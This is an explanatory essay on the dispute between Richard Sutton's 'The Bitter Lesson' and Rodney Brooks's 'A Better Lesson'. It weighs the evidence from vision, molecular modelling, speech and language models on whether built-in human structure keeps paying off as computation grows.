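# Rodney Brooks's "A Better Lesson" and the dispute with Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

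## What Sutton argued and what Brooks answered

In March 2019, two senior researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) published short, opposing essays on how much human knowledge developers should build into AI systems. On 13 March, Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Six days later, Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton was wrong. He wrote that every success so far had also taken a great deal of human ingenuity, and that a fair comparison has to count everything that goes into a solution.

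Richard Sutton is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta. He and Andrew Barto, his former doctoral adviser, laid the foundations of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. They shared the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing (ACM, 2025). When he wrote "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton also worked at DeepMind, whose game-playing programs are some of his best evidence.

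Rodney Brooks is an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, where he directed the AI laboratory and then its larger successor from 1997 to 2007. He helped found iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust AI, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*. Together these companies have put more than 50 million robots into the world, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, according to SNF Nostos' *Rodney Brooks*. Because Brooks builds battery-powered machines, he looks at computation differently from Sutton, who studies learning algorithms, and his reply reflects this.

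### The terms of the dispute

Most of the argument concerns neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that combines many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter. Training means adjusting these numbers step by step until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired outputs. People choose the arrangement of layers and connections, called the architecture, before training starts. Scaling means improving a system by giving it more computation, data or parameters.

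An inductive bias is an assumption inside a learning system that makes it favour some solutions before it has seen any data. Every learner needs one. Suppose a program is told that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6, and must predict what goes with 4. Infinitely many curves pass through those three points, so the program needs some preference, such as one for straight lines, to arrive at 8. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces an early version of this argument to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, which argued that a generalisation that only repeats the training examples predicts nothing beyond them.

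In a neural network, the bias comes partly from the architecture and partly from how people train it. The usual example is the convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small set of learned weights at every position in an image. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that CNNs did far better at computer vision than plain layered networks, which don't reuse weights in this way.

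So neither Sutton nor Brooks can be arguing for a system with no assumptions. They disagree about how specific the assumptions should be and how long they stay useful.

### Sutton's case

Sutton starts with the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this trend as a generalisation of Moore's law. Yet most researchers, he says, have worked as if the computation available to them would stay the same, in which case human knowledge would be nearly the only way to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available.

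He supports this with four historical examples. In chess, most researchers tried to capture how people understand the game. Then in 1997 a machine that relied on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined huge numbers of possible continuations before choosing each move. Go followed the same pattern some twenty years later. Early Go programs relied on human knowledge to avoid search, and Sutton says all of that effort proved "irrelevant, or worse" once researchers applied search effectively at scale. They combined it with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from the results how good a position is.

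Sutton's example from speech recognition is a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in human knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. They lost to entrants who used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that needed much more computation and much less knowledge of speech. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, later used even more computation and even less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers first programmed systems to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features such as those of a method called SIFT. Sutton writes that modern networks use none of these, only convolution and certain kinds of invariance (the output stays the same when the input changes in certain ways), and perform much better.

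Sutton sees a four-step pattern in the history of AI research. Researchers try to build their own knowledge into a system. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders it. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning. Sutton calls this success bitter because it comes at the expense of the approach that people preferred.

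The levelling off matters more to Sutton's argument than the falling price of computation. Suppose, for illustration, that expert knowledge makes a program play as though it had ten times the computation, and that a fixed budget buys twice as much computation every two years. A program without the knowledge will then reach the expert program's present standard in under seven years. But the expert program can use the new computers too, and if both programs gained equally from them, it would keep its tenfold lead. Sutton's argument therefore depends on his further claim that human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that leave it less able to use more computation. He adds that researchers who spend time on one approach have less time for the other, and that they grow attached to the approach they have invested in.

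Sutton thinks the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so he advises researchers to stop building them into AI systems. This includes simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. He wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods", general procedures that can find such structure without a person finding it first.

### Brooks's six objections

Brooks thought Sutton's examples were good but his conclusion was wrong. He had just attended a workshop on deep learning at the National Academy of Sciences, where he reports that task-specific structure was much more popular than Sutton's view. He set out to write a reply shorter than Sutton's post, and the result was 76 words shorter, with his objections numbered.

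1. Image labelling is one of the most celebrated successes of deep learning, and it uses CNNs, whose front end people designed to cope with the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Making a network learn this as well would multiply the cost of training by many orders of magnitude.
2. CNNs lack colour constancy, the human ability to see a surface as the same colour under different lights, and Brooks blames this for a well-known case in which a network took a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. If people have to gather and label enough images to teach the ability, he argues, they are building the knowledge in by another route.
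3. For most learning problems a person still has to devise a suitable architecture and training regime. The human intelligence goes into the system "in a different place and form".
4. People can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from a massive data set. Training also costs more than individuals or even large university departments can pay, and it has begun to leave a significant carbon footprint.
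5. Moore's law is slowing, and faster machines now draw more power. Many small robots cannot carry the computer that a finished network needs, let alone one that could train it.
6. Engineers are responding with special chips that run trained networks on less power. Such chips tie the hardware to particular solutions, and people have to work out which shortcuts leave the results intact.

Brooks repeatedly objects that human work is moved somewhere else and then not counted. He twice calls this "sleight of hand", once about labelled data and once about network design. Sutton's own chess example lends Brooks some support, because the machine that beat Kasparov won with what Sutton calls special hardware and software.

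Brooks's objection about chips challenges Sutton's premise, but on a different measure. Sutton relies on the falling price of computation, while Brooks is talking about how much a single chip can do and how much power it draws. A company can make up for slow chips by buying thousands of them, but a robot can't carry that many.

Brooks ends with his own lesson, that "we have to take into account the total cost of any solution". He counts human design and data work as well as computation, money and energy. So far, he says, every solution has needed substantial ingenuity. He calls it "terribly myopic" to praise a method for saving one kind of ingenuity while ignoring the other kinds it requires.

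### Where the two men part

Sutton and Brooks come closest to direct disagreement over convolution. Sutton names it among the few things that modern vision networks keep. A few sentences later, he lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, but convolution exploits the symmetry that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. Brooks raises this point first in his reply. Sutton's two statements are consistent if he is describing a trend in which vision research has moved from solid shapes and hand-made features to convolution, and may abandon convolution next. On that reading, the essay makes a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

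The bitter lesson may fail in parts of physics. In notes on Sutton's essay, written as an interested outsider, Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in lattice field theory are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers enforce the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to put into mathematics, a distinction Sutton doesn't make in his essay.

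Sutton and Brooks also count human effort differently. Sutton accepts ingenuity that goes into general methods. Asked about the essay in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI does need fancy algorithms, provided that they scale with computation. On this view, a month spent on a better learning algorithm helps with every later problem, whereas a month spent on pawn structure helps only with chess. Brooks counts both months as human effort that the system required. He has a point as long as somebody must still fit the general method to each new problem by hand, as was usually the case in 2019.

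Much of the remaining disagreement arises because Sutton describes a trend and Brooks describes a level. Sutton claims that winning systems contain less built-in knowledge as the decades pass. Brooks claims that they still contain some, and that they also needed plenty of other human work. Both claims can be true, and in chess both are. Deep Blue, the 1997 machine that was Sutton's first example, combined search with human knowledge. It evaluated about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but as Nielsen points out, it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of the game. One feature, which gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file blocked by a certain kind of pawn, proved critical in the second game against Kasparov. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero had no hand-made features and learned chess from the rules and self-play. The drop from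 8,000 features to none is the trend that Sutton describes. But people still designed AlphaZero's network and search procedure, and Brooks would count that work as part of the human contribution.

The reinforcement learning theorist Csaba Szepesvári takes the point about levels further than Brooks did. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022), a survey that discusses both essays, reports Szepesvári's view that structure is always present, both in a network's architecture and in the procedure that adjusts its weights. He also calls it a fallacy that more data and less structure wins, and thinks the history of AI is too short to support such a trend.

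Distinguishing the trend from the level does not settle the dispute, because Sutton and Brooks also give conflicting advice. Sutton sometimes sets the ideal level of built-in knowledge at zero. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him as wanting an agent's mind that "contains nothing specific to the world". He was less strict later in the same lecture, when he predicted that future textbooks will recommend building in some good domain knowledge, while insisting that a system should grow its own knowledge from experience.

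Timing makes the advice even harder to follow. Nielsen complains that "ultimately", a word Sutton's main claim depends on, could mean five years or a hundred. Sutton hints at a timescale slightly longer than a research project, but in his own example, Go lagged chess by two decades. Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Someone who has to ship a robot next year could accept Sutton's entire account of the history and still build knowledge into the robot.

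Brooks overstated Sutton's lesson when he summarized it as "we should just use more computation and that always wins". Sutton had written "ultimately", and in his four-step pattern he used "always" for the short-term help that human knowledge gives. He also did not recommend computation alone. In his account of speech recognition, researchers needed cheap computation and also had to find a way to use it. Brooks's reading is partly understandable, though, because Sutton also called the leveraging of computation "the only thing that matters in the long run".

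In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), Sutton said that starting from human knowledge does not have to be bad, but that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He also called the lesson an empirical observation about seventy years of history, which need not hold for the next seventy. "Always" therefore fairly describes Sutton's view of the past but overstates what he thinks must happen. The "just" in Brooks's summary has no basis in Sutton's essay.

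### The replies of spring 2019

The first comment under Brooks's post says both men are right. The commenter agrees with Sutton about the history of vision, in which filters that networks learned from data beat hand-designed features such as SIFT, and agrees with Brooks that researchers need better ways to encode knowledge in a network's structure. The commenter says this requires constraints that exclude wrong solutions without excluding right ones, and that it is "not at all obvious" how to find them. This idea fills a gap in Sutton's argument. Built-in knowledge causes a plateau when it excludes good solutions, but a constraint that excluded only bad ones could keep helping as computation grows. Convolution may be such a constraint.

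Kat Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, replied on 23 March to both essays and to a third, Andy Kitchen's "A Meta Lesson". Kitchen's position, as she sums it up, is that building systems that learn better ways of learning takes both human ingenuity and massive computation. Bailey thought that the two camps were confusing a measure with a goal. On her reading of the history, researchers took up chess because they believed that a machine could master it only by playing as people do, and then a machine won without doing so. In speech recognition the measure and the goal coincide, since people want a system that recognises words and can test for that. When the goal is as vague as "solving intelligence", a system can do well on the measure without achieving the goal. If she is right, all four of Sutton's histories hold as lessons about engineering, but the two about games, chess and Go, are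 weaker evidence about intelligence than he supposes.

The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling also asked researchers to state their objective first. Hers was to make software for intelligent robots. According to Yuxi Li's summary, she held that when data and computation are not free, fairly general biases help a robot learn from fewer examples.

Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement learning researcher, answered Sutton on Twitter with what he called the "sweet lesson". As Peike Li summarizes it, many of the methods that scale are human inventions, including self-play, reinforcement learning itself and attention, the mechanism that lets a network weigh the parts of its input against one another. This is a weaker objection to Sutton than to anyone who thinks computation has replaced ingenuity, because Sutton wants people to invent general methods and objects only when they build in what they know about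 chess or speech. By 11 April there was also a podcast episode devoted to the two essays, with the computer scientists Michael Littman and Dave Ackley, announced in AIhub's *Computing up* (2019).

Apart from the misreadings, Sutton and Brooks disagree on three matters of fact. Sutton expects built-in structure to lose its value as data and computation grow, but Brooks expects structure like the CNN's to remain useful. Sutton sees learning as a way to take human knowledge out of the system, while Brooks sees the work of supplying that knowledge shifting to the people who label data and design networks. Sutton assumes computation will keep getting cheaper, but Brooks doubts there will be enough chips, power and money, especially for a robot that has to carry its own computer.

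## Does built-in visual structure still pay at large scale?

Brooks's first two objections are both about vision. One concerns the computation needed to learn what convolution builds in, and the other concerns the misread stop sign. Researchers have tested the first quite thoroughly since 2019, mostly without Brooks in mind. The second rests on a single experiment, which doesn't fit his explanation very well.

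### What convolution builds in

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer works through this grid with small filters. A filter that covers 3×3 pixels has 27 learned weights, one for each number it covers. The computer places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each number by its weight, and adds up the results. The sum is large if that part of the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The computer then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights, until it has covered the whole image. The sums form a map of where the pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, each with its own map, and the next layer runs new filters over those maps, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

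The design comes from biology. Around 1960 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field, and others that respond to such an edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area. In 1979 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima imitated both kinds of cell in an artificial network, the neocognitron, which alternated layers of pattern detectors with layers that tolerated small shifts in a pattern's position.

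Convolution greatly reduces the number of weights a layer needs. Suppose a layer takes in a color image of 224×224 pixels and puts out 64 maps of the same size. If the layer were fully connected, each of the 3,211,264 output numbers would have its own weight for each of the 150,528 input numbers, for a total of about 480 billion weights. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of 27 weights each needs only 1,728.

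Two assumptions make this reduction possible. The first is locality, the assumption that nearby pixels are related. If each output depends on only 27 nearby numbers, the layer needs about 87 million weights. The second is weight sharing, which assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere, so one set of weights can serve all 50,176 positions. Locality holds for most photographs, but not for every image. Walton (2025) points out in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* that neighbouring pixels in a QR code don't help to predict one another.

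Brooks wrote, as many people do, that convolution handles "translational invariance". Strictly, it gives translation equivariance, which means that if a cat moves ten pixels to the left, so do its traces in the feature maps. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) defines equivariance as f(g·x) = g·f(x), where f is the network, x the input and g a shift or some other transformation. Invariance would be f(g·x) = f(x), meaning that the answer "cat" stays the same wherever the cat is. Some invariance comes from pooling, in which a layer keeps only the largest or average value in each small neighbourhood and so discards exact positions. The rest has to come from training. In *SEIS* (2026), the deepest layer of an image classifier scored about 0.41 for invariance when the training images included randomly transformed copies, and about 0.28 when they did not.

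### Transformers against convolutional networks

The year after Brooks's post, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of this structure in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They used a transformer, a network from language processing that lets every part of its input draw on every other part and computes from the input how much weight to give each. They cut each image into squares of 16×16 pixels, turned each square into a list of numbers, and added a learned code for its position. The transformer then treated the squares like words in a sentence. At the start of training, the position codes held no information about which squares were neighbours.

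The built-in structure helped when there was little training data. When the team trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, the transformers scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size. On 9 million images from a larger collection, a small transformer still did much worse than a CNN of about the same speed, but on 90 million it did better. After training on all 303 million, the largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large CNN trained on the same collection. It also used about a quarter of the computation, 2,500 core-days on Google's TPU chips against 9,900. The team acknowledges that differences in the training schedule may explain part of that gap, but in a controlled comparison the transformers still needed only a quarter to a half as much computation for the same performance, whereas Brooks had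 expected computation to rise by many orders of magnitude.

The network also learned some of the missing geometry. By the end of training, neighbouring squares had similar position codes, and so did squares in the same row or column.

Later work found that convolutional networks (CNNs) performed about as well as transformers at large scale. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier studies had compared new transformers with old CNNs trained with less compute. They trained a more recent CNN, NFNet, on roughly 4 billion labelled images and compared it with published transformers, whose training compute they estimated for the same type of chip.

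| Network | Type | Training computation (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | CNN | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The comparison slightly favours the CNN, because its designers had tuned it for that chip. Smith and colleagues concluded that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", since data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. Their results support only half of that lesson, though, because convolution showed no sign of the levelling-off that Sutton expects, even at 4 billion images. *CoAtNet* (2021) did at least as well by combining convolution with attention, matching ViT-G/14 with 1.5 times less computation.

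### Down to single pixels

The vision transformer still had some of the old structure. Cutting the image into squares builds in some locality, because the network handles the 256 pixels of a square together from the start. The network also shares weights by applying the same ones to every square. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) tried to remove both in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*.

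Transformers turned out not to need locality, the built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related. Researchers gave a transformer individual pixels as an unordered set, with position codes that it had to learn from scratch. On CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 tiny images, a small model scored 86.4% with individual pixels and 83.7% with squares of 2×2 pixels. On shrunken ImageNet pictures, the largest model scored 76.9% with pixels and 75.6% with squares.

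In a separate test, the team shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way before cutting it into squares. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 57.6% when nearly all the pixels had moved. After such a shuffle, each square contains pixels from all over the picture, so weights that suit one square no longer suit the next. The team suspects that accuracy fell because the shuffle made weight sharing less useful as well as removing locality, and it concluded that removing both is "not yet feasible". Researchers have therefore learned to do without locality, which saved a factor of about 5,600 in the earlier example, but not without weight sharing, which saved a factor of about 50,000.

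Doing without locality also takes far more computation. An image of 224×224 pixels contains 196 squares but 50,176 pixels. A standard transformer compares every item with every other, so using pixels instead of squares increases the number of comparisons about 65,000-fold. Brooks's estimate is closest to the truth here. Still, in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) processed all 50,176 pixels with a medium-sized model and reached 84.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy kept improving as they shrank the squares down to single pixels. This evidence suggests that the squares save computation but somewhat reduce accuracy, as Sutton would expect of built-in structure. But if we count the total cost, as Brooks wants, a 65,000-fold saving in comparisons is an excellent reason to keep them.

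Brooks could reply that people have put the knowledge back through the squares, the position codes, and the random cropping and shifting of training images. The squares are a fair example, but the pixel experiments show that a network can manage without them. The position codes are a weak example because they start out with no information about position, and when Nguyen and colleagues left them out, accuracy dropped by only about 1.5 points.

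Brooks has a stronger case with the shifted images. Someone who shifts a picture of a cat and keeps the label "cat" is supplying the knowledge that position doesn't matter, which is what Brooks said people had designed CNNs to handle. This takes far less design work than a new architecture, but it still relies on human knowledge. Weight sharing is harder to classify. A transformer also shares weights across the words of a sentence, so nobody added the sharing specifically for vision, and Sutton can reasonably call it part of a general method.

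Rezaee (2026) found a similar pattern outside vision in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised networks. The review concluded that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated". Researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry had tried presenting their data as text, found it insufficient, and added a separate component to represent the structure. That supports Brooks, but only for data that people have turned into text, whereas the vision transformer works on the pixels themselves.

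Learned structure is also less dependable than built-in structure. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examines 410 image classifiers and finds that more data, larger models and better training improved equivariance more than an architectural change designed to improve it. But the networks were less equivariant on new images than on their training images, and the gap grew for images unlike any in the training set.

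### Symmetry in models of molecules

Photographs are an awkward test case because nobody can state exactly which changes leave a cat looking like a cat. In physics, such rules can be stated exactly. Chemists train networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom, instead of running slow quantum-mechanical calculations. If a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. Designers can build this rule into the network or let the network learn it from rotated examples. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) presents the choice as a case of Sutton's bitter lesson, and reports the opposing view that such symmetries are "truths about the world" rather than rules of thumb.

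Researchers in this field can also measure the levelling-off on which Sutton's argument depends. A network's error often falls with computation according to a power law, error = F × C^(−γ), where C is the computation and F and γ are constants for a given design. A larger γ means the error falls faster. If built-in structure lowers γ, the plain network will eventually overtake the structured one, as Sutton predicts. If γ is the same for both, the structured network keeps the same proportional lead. If structure raises γ, that lead grows.

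Brehmer and colleagues trained two transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide, one of them with the symmetries of space built in. They varied the computation a thousandfold, and the symmetric transformer was ahead by a similar factor at every budget. It was also ahead when data was limited, but training the plain transformer on rotated and shifted copies of the data largely closed that gap.

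In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular samples and found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale. The last column of the table is calculated from γ.

| Network | How it treats rotation | γ | Extra computation to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Nothing built in | 0.142 | about 130-fold |
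| EGNN | Tracks simple directions | 0.173 | about 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles | 0.255 | about 15-fold |
| eSEN | Tracks detailed directional patterns | 0.403 | about 6-fold |

If these slopes continued, more computation would make built-in symmetry more valuable, the reverse of what Sutton expects. But the four networks differ in more than how they treat symmetry, although eSEN itself also improved faster when its directional patterns were more detailed. The plain network was a basic one that got worse as the researchers added layers. Each model also had to fit in the memory of a single graphics chip, and the main runs went through the data only once.

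Larger experiments in 2026 point the other way. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, by Qu, Wood and colleagues, tested a transformer that has to learn rotation from data, with and without hand-designed codes for angles and distances. With 4 million training samples, removing the codes raised the error in the forces by about 10%. With 102 million, the difference was under 3%, the error in the energy was slightly lower without the codes, and the model ran more than three times as fast without them. This happened only in the larger of the two models tested. The smaller one still benefited from the codes at 102 million samples, so the network seems to need size as well as data to replace them.

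In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) compared PET, a network that learns rotation, with eSEN, the winner in the table above. The two scored almost the same on a leading benchmark for discovering materials, at 0.924 and 0.925. On a collection of small molecules, PET had the lower energy error in all seven categories and the lower force error in five. PET needed three times as many passes through the molecular data, but each pass took less computation. The team estimates that total training computation was about equal, so this is another case in which learning a piece of structure did not take orders of magnitude more.

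The reason may lie in how designers build the symmetry in. A rule about rotation excludes only wrong answers, so in principle it should never hold a network back. But Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that the standard mathematics for enforcing the rule takes so much computation for detailed directional patterns that designers usually truncate it. The truncated version then excludes some right answers too. In a test on gold crystals, truncated networks could not fit the most detailed patterns at all, and their predictions of other patterns in new crystals were often no better than a guess of zero. This looks like a clear case of the complication that Sutton blames for the levelling-off.

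Even these stripped-down models do not learn everything. Qu and colleagues still build in translation, the interchangeability of identical atoms and the conservation of energy. Bigi and colleagues explain the choice by estimating how many transformed copies of a structure a network would have to see in order to learn each symmetry:

- For reflection through a point, two copies are enough.
- For rotation, about 20,000 copies are needed, which is feasible with large data sets.
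- For shifts, the figure is about a million in a small repeating crystal cell, and infinite in open space.
- For swapping 30 neighbouring atoms, it is 30 factorial, a number with 33 digits.

Brooks's "many orders of magnitude" therefore holds up well in chemistry for shifts, the symmetry he named. An image has edges, which limits the problem to 50,176 whole-pixel positions in the earlier example, but that is still nearly five orders of magnitude if a network has to learn each position separately. The vision transformers didn't have to, because they shared weights. They show that a network can do without convolution, but not whether it can learn about position efficiently with no built-in help.

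Built-in symmetry also has the advantage of being exact. In the tests in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), networks with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 for symmetry, mostly a perfect 1.000, while networks that had learned it scored close to zero. Errors in learned symmetry are often harmless, and Abbott and colleagues found that they had little effect on most measurable properties, but occasionally they change the result. When Bigi and colleagues started from an unstable arrangement of titanium atoms, slight asymmetries in PET's predictions let the crystal change to a different structure. An exactly symmetric model would have kept it in the original arrangement.

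### The stop sign and colour constancy

Brooks's second objection refers to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and got a network to read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers worked in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Brooks described the network as one trained for autonomous driving, but the researchers built their own sign classifiers for the study, with accuracies of 91% and 95.7% on standard test sets, and did not test a carmaker's system. His phrase "some pieces of tape" also makes the error sound accidental, although the researchers designed the stickers to cause it.

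The lack of colour constancy explains little of this, since the error came from stickers, not a change in the light. Classifiers with no colour constancy stage correctly identified the great majority of ordinary signs. The researchers also used a single sticker to make a widely used image classifier label a microwave oven as a phone, and colour does not distinguish microwaves from phones. The weakness is more general than Brooks supposed, because a pattern that people would ignore can change a network's answer. He could still argue that a system that reliably recognised the sign as red, and speed limit signs as white, could have rejected the wrong answer. That is plausible, but the study did not test it, and someone could presumably design stickers to defeat such a check as well.

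Colour constancy does not have to be built in by hand either. By the mid-2010s researchers were training CNNs to estimate the colour of the light in a photograph, which is the main step in correcting for it. The training photographs included a colour chart that the photographer had placed in the scene. Brooks was right that somebody has to prepare such data, but placing a chart is much less work than building the massive labelled collections he had in mind.

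The stop sign result also depended on the type of system. A classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, while a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that signs altered to fool a classifier did not fool detectors, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their attack to YOLO, a popular detector.

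## Was human work removed or moved elsewhere?

The vision experiments tested one piece of human design, but Brooks's criticism that human work only moves elsewhere is broader. He returned to it at much greater length in September 2025, this time including speech and language.

### Choosing the ends

End-to-end learning means training one system to go from input to final output, with no hand-written stages between. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks concedes that the new methods clearly beat everything before them, and that in speech and vision it was critical to leave as much as possible to learning. In speech, that meant throwing out the explicit phoneme models that had dominated the field. This is close to Sutton's own history of speech recognition. But Brooks objects that people still decide what the "ends" are before the learning starts.

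A computer could feed a network the plain output of a microphone, a list of loudness readings. Engineers usually process it first. They might take 16,000 readings a second and boost the high frequencies, which help to identify consonants. Then they cut the signal into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, or 400 readings each. For every frame, a calculation called the Fourier transform measures the energy at each frequency, and a bank of filters adds up the energy in bands that roughly match human hearing. The network gets only those totals. Brooks traces these steps to twentieth-century telephone engineers, who wanted to fit more calls onto a wire and so had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs.

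This front end contains knowledge of human hearing but little about speech. It has no words or phonemes, and the same steps work for both Finnish and English.

For large language models (LLMs), Brooks points to tokens and embeddings. Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces such as "run" and "ing". A vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens covers English. The network then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that had 12,288 entries in OpenAI's GPT-3. Tokens with related meanings end up with similar embeddings.

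People supply less of a language model's tokens and embeddings than Brooks suggests. They choose how many tokens they want, and a program finds them by counting which strings of letters occur often. The embeddings in GPT-style models are ordinary weights, which the main training adjusts along with all the others, although Brooks describes them as the product of a separate, earlier exercise. People choose only how many numbers each embedding contains.

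Networks can also do without either front end. In *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), Baevski and colleagues at Facebook trained a network directly on loudness readings. It learned first from 53,000 hours of speech without transcripts, then from ten minutes of transcribed speech. On a standard test of clearly read audiobooks, its word error rate was 4.8% using a separate language model. The design still reflected some human choices. The network's first layers were convolutional, and each of their outputs covered 25 milliseconds of sound, the same length as a traditional frame.

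Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta did something similar for text in *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024). Their model reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and groups them as it reads, making longer groups where the next byte is easy to predict. With 8 billion parameters, it matched a token-based model trained with the same amount of computation. Accepting slightly lower test scores could cut the computation needed to run it by up to half.

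So the front ends seem more convenient than necessary. Brooks is right that the famous successes had them, but his claim that the successes relied on them is harder to defend when networks do about as well without them.

The transformer is a better example, though Brooks mentions it only in passing, as a "massive amount of human-generated architecture and engineering". Sutton largely agrees with him here, and in his interview with Patel, also in September 2025, he made almost exactly the same point as Brooks's third objection from 2019. Sutton said that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, will solve the problems in the training data but does nothing to make the network handle new ones well. When a network does handle them well, he said, "the researchers did it", by trying one design after another until something worked.

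### Human knowledge in language models

Many people cite "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to build ever larger language models, so Patel asked Sutton whether these models were an example of it. Sutton was doubtful, saying that they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Adding more of that knowledge improves the models and feels good, which to Sutton sounds like the early steps of the historical pattern he described. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, because they won't be limited by the supply of human text.

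Brooks had just made the same observation. He wrote that AI companies employ thousands of people to prepare data sets, and that this contradicts the idea of keeping humans out of the loop. The two men therefore agree that the most successful AI systems so far are full of human knowledge, which they seemed to dispute in 2019. Brooks thinks this shows that success needs people, while Sutton thinks it shows that this particular success won't last.

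Sutton's inference is difficult to test. In a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he called LLMs a positive example of the bitter lesson because they scaled so well with computation, and also a negative one because the internet is finite. Since LLMs can be examples of both kinds, the lesson doesn't predict much about them. A system that learned from experience alone and beat LLMs at their own tasks would settle the matter, but nobody has built one yet.

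Patel suggested a compromise in which models start from human text and then build on it through reinforcement learning. He pointed out that such models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning with known rules, while the consequences of actions in the physical world "have to be learned" from that world.

The compromise has a practical reason, though, because a program that learns by trial and error gets no reward to learn from unless it sometimes succeeds. Random play wins some chess games, but random typing almost never produces a correct proof. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work for LLMs partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. If so, human text gave these systems more than a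 temporary boost, because it made learning from experience possible in areas where an untrained network would have earned almost no reward.

In 2026 Sutton put his own view into practice by founding Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. The Toronto company aims to build agents that keep learning while they operate. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas".

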